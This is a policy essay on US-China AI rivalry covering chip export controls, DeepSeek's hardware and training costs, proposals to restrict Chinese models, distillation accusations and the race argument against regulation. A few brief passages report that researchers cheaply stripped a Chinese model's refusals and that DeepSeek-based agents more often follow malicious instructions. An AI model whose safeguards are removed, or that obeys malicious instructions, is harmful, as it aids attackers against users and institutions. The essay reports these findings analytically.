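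Chips remain useful for years, so a ban affects models only when developers need to replace their chips or add more. Allen called this the "lagging impact" of the first controls. Because of this lag, a Chinese model could match an American one in January 2025 even if the later controls were well designed.

The explanation gets weaker with time. Three years after the October 2023 update, the best Chinese model was about three months behind on one index. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers had other sources of chips, including legal H20s, rented chips and smuggled ones. CSIS reports that large-scale smuggling of H100s had begun by early 2024, after the legal substitutes disappeared. Journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The total is at least $800 million, close to the amount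 Amodei thought smugglers could hide.

### How many H100s DeepSeek had

Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 H100s suggested that smuggling explained its success. The H100 was never legal to sell in China. SemiAnalysis's estimates, as CSIS gives them, describe a more mixed collection:

| Chip | Estimated number | When Chinese companies could buy it legally |
|---|---|---|
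| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |
| H20 | 30,000 | Still legal in January 2025 |

The last three are all Hopper chips and add up to 50,000, so Wang may have applied a figure for the whole generation to the H100 alone. Amodei admitted making the same mistake when he spoke of "50,000 H100's" in interviews, and he corrected it in a footnote to his essay.

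Ten thousand H100s would still be a serious breach of the controls, but the public evidence for them is thin. SemiAnalysis cited anonymous industry sources. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s since the controls began, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Proof of smuggling would embarrass Nvidia, and DeepSeek would have good reason to conceal it. CSIS points out that DeepSeek's methods are well suited to chips with slow connections, which is good evidence that it used H800s but does not show that it had no other chips.

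DeepSeek said in the journal Nature in September 2025 that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s for $294,000. It also admitted for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments with a smaller model. Reuters reported that the R1 training took 80 hours. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $82,000, so the $294,000 must include other stages. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the figure excludes the roughly $6 million for V3.

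In January, SemiAnalysis suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's computing needs because doing so would show it had more chips than its account suggested. The figure DeepSeek has since disclosed, if accurate, counts against that suspicion. By DeepSeek's figures, neither V3 nor R1 required smuggled chips. The two models are therefore better evidence for Allen's point about timing than for the claim that smuggling defeated the controls.

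### The strongest case against the controls

The best argument against the controls is Jensen Huang's point that they hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and it does not depend on DeepSeek. The controls might delay China for a few years but leave it with its own chip industry. The United States would then have lost both the Chinese market and the ability to cut off China's chip supply in a crisis.

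The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes this argument, citing what Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping at a meeting in February 2025. Ren said recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about chip production, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. He had reason to sound confident, because he was reporting to the leader whose government supports the effort. Huawei's processors were reportedly still well behind Nvidia's in July 2026. But even Allen, who supports the controls, concedes that they can at best slow China down.

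The argument assumes that Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia if the United States had let them, but events in 2026 cast doubt on that. After the United States approved sales of the H200, the Chinese government restricted them itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese government let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under its own case-by-case licenses, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

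The American controls may have made Beijing so determined. If they did, lifting them would not undo the damage, so the argument is stronger as a criticism of the 2022 decision than as a reason to lift the controls now.

Critics also count Nvidia's lost sales against the controls. Allen replies that Nvidia could sell every chip its manufacturer, TSMC, produced, so selling chips to China would have meant fewer for other customers, mostly American ones. That is a good answer while chips are scarce, but it does not apply to chips Nvidia had already built for China, such as its unsold H20 stock in 2025.

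### Where China would be without the controls

Benchmarks measure only the actual gap between American and Chinese models. The effect of export controls is the difference between that gap and the one there would be if China could buy chips freely.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power used for AI was growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of methods threefold, or 13.8-fold together. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on the product of the two. A developer with k times as much computing power would then reach a given level earlier by

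12 × ln k / ln 13.8 months.

Suppose also that China is seven months behind, its average lag since 2023 on Epoch's index.

| Chinese computing power without controls | Delay caused by the controls | China's position without controls |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | None | 7 months behind |
| Twice as much | 3.2 months | 3.8 months behind |
| Four times as much | 6.3 months | 0.7 months behind |
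| Ten times as much | 10.5 months | 3.5 months ahead |

The measured gap is seven months in every row. In the top row, the controls achieve nothing, perhaps because Chinese companies already rent or smuggle all the chips they could afford. In the bottom row, the controls are the only reason the United States is ahead. A smaller measured gap would change the last column but would not show which row is true.

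The formula probably exaggerates the value of chips to a follower. By the same calculation, a developer with a twentieth of the leaders' computing power should be almost fourteen months behind. DeepSeek reportedly had about that much, but CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro only about eight months behind. Followers can save computing power by learning from the leaders' published methods and from their models' outputs. On the other hand, the formula leaves out any chips that American developers would lose to Chinese buyers.

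Estimates of how many chips China would have bought vary widely. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* describes a scenario in which tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips go to China, which then overtakes the United States. Later license records suggest a smaller but still large number. Chipmakers had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China by May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Commerce Department approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each of those allowances is larger than the total number of Hopper chips that DeepSeek was thought to have in January 2025.

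Chinese companies evidently wanted many more chips than they had, so the top row of the table is unlikely. But because Beijing limits imports, ending the American controls would not have given them unrestricted access. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers somewhat, but nobody has shown whether the delay is closer to one month or ten.

### The reasons officials gave

American policy on AI chips changed direction several times between April 2025 and November 2026. Officials gave many reasons, but a narrow gap between Chinese and American models was not prominent among them.

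| Date | Decision | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Require a license to sell the H20 to China | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | Withdraw the diffusion rule | Innovation, burdens on companies, relations with other countries |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology; a trade deal |
| August 2025 | Take 15% of the proceeds | Revenue |
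| December 2025 | Allow H200 sales | Revenue, jobs, manufacturing |
| January 2026 | Review H200 applications case by case | Changes in technology |
| November 2026 | Require licenses for data centers abroad that serve Chinese firms | China's indirect access to American chips |

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule near the end of its term, five days before DeepSeek released R1. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to American AI chips. The Commerce Department withdrew it two days before companies would have had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. The announcement did not mention DeepSeek or how close Chinese models were to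 American ones.

In the same announcement, the Bureau, which administers export controls, warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend processors and of letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips. Officials were loosening the rules for other countries while still treating Chinese access to American chips as a danger.

The H20 decisions are harder to reconcile. In April, Nvidia told investors that the government wanted a license requirement because the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. Three months later the administration reversed itself, Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. He also linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese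 rare-earth magnets.

Lutnick's point about dependence concerns Huawei's chips rather than DeepSeek's models, and it closely resembles Jensen Huang's case for selling to China. The H20 could have ended up in a Chinese supercomputer in July as easily as in April. Chinese models also looked close to American ones in both months, so near parity alone cannot explain both the ban and its reversal.

When Trump approved H200 exports in December, he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and announced that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and that he had already told Xi about it. He spoke of keeping America's lead in AI and did not say that China had nearly caught up.

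The Bureau turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. Until then, it had effectively presumed it would refuse such licenses. Under the rule, applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the buyer had proper screening procedures, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips. The supply condition addresses Allen's worry that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

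### Few shipments and a new rule

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the number companies had applied to sell. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to release the records on 19 November (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The Information reported that Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections (cited in Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026).

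The records list the sales of these chips as approved but not shipped, and Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The H200 approvals therefore came too late to explain Kimi K3, which Moonshot released two days after Kessler's testimony.

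Under the Commerce Department's latest rule, issued on 16 November, exporters will need a license to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal over Huang and the data-center company Megaspeed. The rule came as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). In July 2025, by contrast, the administration loosened a control as part of a trade deal.

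The rule takes effect in February 2027. Practitioners in Shanghai said Chinese developers train their largest models mostly on hardware they reach through partners abroad. If that is true and the Commerce Department enforces the rule, the next generation of Chinese models should give better evidence than DeepSeek's R1 did of how much the chips matter.

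## Proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States

American officials also considered limiting Americans' use of Chinese models. Their interest outlasted that of investors. It revived with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and officials were still making new proposals in November. But the rules in effect by then mostly covered the government and its contractors, and private companies could still download and use almost any Chinese model.

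### Bans on DeepSeek

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, and several other states and federal departments soon did the same. They were mainly worried about how DeepSeek handled data. In April, the House Select Committee on China (2025) accused DeepSeek of covertly sending American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party and of shaping its answers to fit Party propaganda. The committee concluded that DeepSeek's website and app served as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" (quoted in CyberScoop).

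That accusation concerns the service DeepSeek runs, not the weights it publishes. A company can download R1 and run it on its own servers without sending DeepSeek anything, so a ban on the app does not affect this use.

In June 2025, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, proposed a broader restriction, the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China or other foreign adversaries, unless Congress and the White House budget office approved an exception. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* linked the bill to DeepSeek's success in rivaling OpenAI and Google at a fraction of the cost.

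Federal restrictions grew in 2026. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, barring them from defense contracts starting at the end of that month. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). By late October, Washington had also banned DeepSeek from government agencies. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) said the ban might influence which models software firms and cloud providers chose.

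### Measures the administration dropped in 2025

The Trump administration considered four measures in 2025 that could have affected private companies, according to Axios.

| Measure | How it would work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Suppliers need a license to send American goods, software or technology to a listed company | Does not remove published weights |
| Security advisory | Agencies warn companies about the risks of Chinese AI | Has no legal force |
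| Hosting order | American companies may host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Hard to apply to private copies |
| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department restricts foreign technology that it considers a security risk | Officials must find out who uses the model |

An Entity List designation probably would not cut off American access to open-weight models, although Axios described it as effectively cutting off access. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI still used that model for its Firefox attacks. A listing might do more damage to a developer that depends on selling access or buying American technology.

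The hosting order could have been close to a ban in practice, because no cloud provider can guarantee that a model is secure, and few would accept unlimited liability for one they offer cheaply.

Unnamed sources told Axios that officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four measures. If that is right, Chinese models' near parity with American ones did not persuade the administration to restrict them in 2025, even though DeepSeek released R1 that year.

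### Why downloadable weights are hard to ban

A government can block a website or order a company to stop selling a product, but people who have copied a model's weights can keep using them without further contact with the developer. Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that this could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

Companies can also modify and rename a model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither DoorDash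 nor Airbnb, which also used Chinese models, had paid a Chinese developer, so a search for payments would have missed both.

Officials have more control over the use of Chinese models where it is visible, such as at cloud providers and federal contractors. Rules for these companies could greatly reduce that use, though a determined engineer could still download a model.

### The revival after Kimi K3

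Kimi K3's scores were one of several reasons that efforts to restrict Chinese models revived in July 2026. Axios reported that some officials who had resisted the earlier proposals, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and that officials focused on national security had become more influential. Fears about cyberattacks had also grown.

President Trump threatened to block Chinese models, but a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the likely approach would be "slower and more durable". It would combine government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

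The administration soon made its position more specific. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended using distillation to make smaller, more efficient models but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This distinction let the administration threaten Moonshot without opposing open-weight models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

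That same week, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. K3's high coding rank had helped cause the alarm, but it was a poor indicator of how much K3 would help an attacker.

In August, the White House adopted a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework left out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it explicitly stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

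### The distillation accusations

Suspicion that DeepSeek had copied American models began soon after it released R1, when reports suggested that OpenAI had found evidence. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have since reported distillation that broke their terms of service. The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI said the activity continued and changed form when the company tried to stop it, and that Google and Anthropic cited suspicious activity on their own systems. These companies are well placed to detect distillation, but they also compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of their records.

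In April 2026, Kratsios accused China of taking American developers' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then began raising the issue with other governments. Bill Huizenga, a House Republican, proposed a law that would direct the government to identify offenders and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

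The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly tried to hide this by spreading their requests over many providers and using gray-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

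Some of the dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after R1, and three of those eight, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used some of the eight for later updates to R1 and V3, but not for the original models that caused the alarm in January 2025. The dates are a reason not to treat every item on the list as established, but they do not refute the broader accusation, because the list also includes older models such as GPT-4o.

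The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the advisory's sharpest line. The omission matters if DeepSeek did get valuable training data through distillation. But the figure covered only chip time, so it would have left out the cost of data from any source.

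According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, which was off the market for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but those answers can hardly explain how Moonshot built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center told DW that K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and other resources. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

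The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threatened sanctions and bans "technological bullying". DeepSeek had already said that OpenAI answers ended up in V3's training data unintentionally.

The advisory told American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share information with one another and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. It did not restrict anyone's use of Chinese models. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Chan compared detecting distillers to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" because their requests are mixed in with a vast number of legitimate ones.

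### The disclosure plan of November 2026

On 18 November, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not determine whether the idea was gaining support.

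Disclosure would be a milder measure than an Entity List designation or a hosting order, even though the best Chinese model was by then closer to the American frontier than any had been in 2025. A smaller gap therefore did not always lead to harsher proposals. Diplomacy better explains the mild plan. Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Reuters noted that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

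Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, responded that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that American providers host the few Chinese models it uses. A disclosure rule that required only a list of models would not show customers whether a company uses Qwen for one task or for everything.

### The House chairmen's report

Two days later, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the timing was awkward for the president, who had returned from Shenzhen hours earlier after speaking warmly about China.

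In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen argued that models would be harder to trace than equipment on a cell tower.

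They are right about tracing, as Composer 2 shows, but their comparison is weaker on the cost of removal. DoorDash told them that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. That is expensive for one company, but not much like replacing hardware across rural America.

The chairmen made twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, create a standard for recording where models come from, and support American open-weight models. The chairmen did not propose a general ban on private use. Both men will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take over the House in January, but their proposals could survive.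 Krishnamoorthi's support for the 2025 bill suggests that at least the limits on federal use appeal to some Democrats.

### Which worries depend on parity

The chairmen had several worries about Chinese models, and only one depends on the models being nearly as good as American ones.

| Worry | Evidence cited | If Chinese models were a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| China is catching up | High scores for K3 and later models | The worry would mostly disappear |
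| The models are insecure or easy to misuse | Cheap removal of safeguards; weaknesses in tests | Much of it would remain |
| American companies depend on them | 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site | It would remain if the models were still good enough for their price |

The chairmen combined the first two worries when they discussed cybersecurity. They wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, citing an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview five months earlier, so the finding suggests a lag only one month shorter than the six months they cited. Epoch estimated the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months that October.

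The chairmen's stronger evidence does not depend on how close Chinese models are to American ones. Researchers reduced the share of dangerous requests that Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also described attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but restricting American companies' use of DeepSeek would not stop such an attacker.

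CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in June, before K3. It recommended judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as how far behind they are, and reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

Dependence on Chinese models is a separate concern. In *Two Loops* (2026), the USCC, a congressional advisory commission on China, warned that the United States could lose users and influence over technical standards even while its best models kept a narrow lead. Whether Chinese models have caught up matters only indirectly here, because companies are more likely to adopt a cheap model if it is also good.

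### Objections to restrictions

American companies that use Chinese models object to restrictions mainly because of cost. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, named Coinbase's Brian Armstrong and Lindy's Flo Crivello among executives who had publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to save money. Reuters reported that a federal website also used a Chinese model, from Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

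Critics of a ban also say it would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies, according to Uko. Lawfare pointed out that capable open-weight models threaten the leading American companies' business regardless of how good K3 is. The cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery took the other side, telling Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to cut their initial costs.

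Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all AI models, American and Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. This would address dangerous capabilities without requiring officials to decide who is ahead. But it would not solve the problem of downloads, and testing the published model could miss what someone can do with it after spending $4,400 to remove its safeguards. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also published by Just Security, argues for combining tests with restrictions on Chinese models.

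Another difficulty is the lack of good American substitutes. In the ranking the chairmen used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They proposed giving American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and having government agencies use their products. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts produced a model of similar quality and price, companies would lose little by giving up Chinese models, and a ban would matter much less.

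## The race with China as an argument against AI regulation

American politicians and companies have also cited competition with China as a reason to have fewer AI rules at home. Their argument usually runs as follows:

1. The American lead over China is small.
2. Safety rules slow American developers down.
3. Losing to China would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.
4. The rules should therefore wait.

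Only the claim about the lead requires near parity. Rules could slow developers, and losing could be disastrous, however far behind China was. But the size of the lead affects how much delay the United States can afford. Suppose that American rules have no effect on how fast China progresses:

| Effect of the rules | With a 7-month lead | With a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Each American model comes out a month later | Lead falls to 6 months and stays there | Lead falls to 2 months and stays there |
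| American progress slows by 10% | Lead is gone in almost 6 years | Lead is gone in 2.5 years |

Even with only a three-month lead, the United States would stay ahead if a rule delayed each release by a month, for instance to allow time for testing. Near parity is a better argument against rules that slow research year after year. The table may also overstate the danger, because a fast follower that learns from American models would probably slow down too if American progress slowed.

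### The argument in official statements

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, fifteen days after Nvidia's record loss, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He never named China or DeepSeek, and he called the United States "the leader in AI" without suggesting that its lead was small. He did warn against cheap, subsidized technology from "authoritarian regimes", which listeners could easily take to mean China. He also gave reasons for light regulation unrelated to China, such as the cost of European rules to small firms and the tendency of large companies to ask for rules that protect them from competitors. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech mainly as an attack on European policy.

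Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, made China the subject of a hearing on 8 May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race". He said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Afterward he said that losing would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

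In his opening remarks at the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was proud that America was "leading in AI so significantly", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). But when Cruz asked whether the United States was ahead of China, Altman said it was and added that China was not far behind. The headline of Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* paraphrased this as "barely ahead".

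Altman had welcomed regulation at a Senate hearing two years earlier. This time he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025) describes the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also wanted to "win against China", but she concluded that Congress should fund research, enforce export controls and pass a bill on technical standards for AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most. On that view, a few months' lead in capability matters less, and safety standards might help if they made foreign customers trust American products.

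Cruz's main evidence that rules slow a country down was Europe. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50% larger. He attributed the gap to technology and shale energy, but growth from shale isn't evidence about the effect of technology rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites research that attributes Europe's lag in technology mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, and restrictive immigration and labor rules.

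In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a much larger bill. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose to China without it. Congress did not enact the ban. A lead of a few months is a poor reason for a ten-year ban, because it would have stayed in force through many generations of models, whichever country was ahead.

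Companies had asked for something similar that March. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI complained that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". Complying with many different laws may well take developers more time. But this is not an argument against regulation itself, because a strict national law would replace the patchwork as well as a weak one would.

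### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

Americans were citing competition with China as an argument against regulation long before R1. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The quotations below are from Abiri, except Trump's, which is from Rendall and colleagues.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What the speaker wanted |
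|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Senator Chuck Schumer | China's Communist Party "could leap ahead" | A framework for AI legislation |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei | A pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" | Action on AI's risks, but no pause |
| 15 January 2025 | President Joe Biden | "America — not China — must lead the world" | American leadership with safeguards |
| 27 January 2025 | David Sacks | R1 shows the race "will be very competitive" | An end to Biden's AI order |
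| March 2025 | OpenAI | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state laws |
| May 2025 | Ted Cruz | "America has to beat China" | No European-style rules |
| September 2026 | President Donald Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | No slowdown |

Schumer spoke of what China might do, whereas Sacks could point to a model DeepSeek had already released. R1 therefore gave opponents of regulation evidence that the US lead was small. But Sacks used R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made. Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before most investors noticed it.

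The speakers before R1 mostly wanted some safeguards, and those after it mostly wanted fewer rules. R1 is not the only possible cause of this change, because a new government took office on the day it was released. Seven quotations are also too few to show how common each view was. The argument does not seem to depend on near parity, since a politician who thinks the lead is large can still say that rules would put it at risk. Trump, for example, also said that the United States was "leading China, and all others".

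### Whether haste would win a lasting lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument against rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it works only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause serious delay, and being first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Near parity between American and Chinese models makes speed seem urgent, but it also makes a lasting American lead less plausible. If China can match each American advance within months, moving faster gives the United States only a few months of advantage, while the harms of unsafe development could last much longer.

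To show how quickly leads disappear, Abiri cites Stanford's finding that the top American model's lead in user votes shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point, as does the 2.7% that Stanford reported a year later. Abiri also compares DeepSeek's $6 million training cost with roughly $100 million for American competitors, with a caveat about DeepSeek's other costs. So a critic of deregulation also benefited from making the gap look small, and used some of the same weak evidence as supporters of deregulation.

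Lags measured in months are better evidence, but they support only part of Abiri's conclusion. American developers could not keep an advance to themselves for long, but they stayed ahead by an average of seven months on Epoch's index. A country that is always seven months ahead has a lasting lead, even if its rival eventually matches each advance.

Some supporters of racing believe that a lead of a few months could be enough to win permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to eventually do most AI research, so the country with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest. Even a small lead would then grow until nobody could catch up, and the leader could develop weapons that disarm its opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead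 of mere months could be decisive".

If Aschenbrenner is right, past copying is weak evidence about the future, because followers would no longer be able to keep up. But this is a forecast, and it assumes that the winners could control an AI far more capable than themselves, since winning would offer no protection if they could not.

### How much rules slow developers

Much of Abiri's evidence that good rules need not slow innovation comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator authorized firms 40% faster after they tested products under its supervision, in what is called a regulatory sandbox. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples show that reviews can be faster, but opponents of AI rules are comparing review with no review at all, and even a fast review takes time. Abiri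 also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that cost more than $50 billion a year.

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and requires a security assessment before a model's public launch. Sacks nevertheless wrote that Biden had hampered American companies with his order without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". Chinese officials did drop a plan for blanket licensing in 2023, and Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry, but Chinese developers still had to get through a review that American developers did not face.

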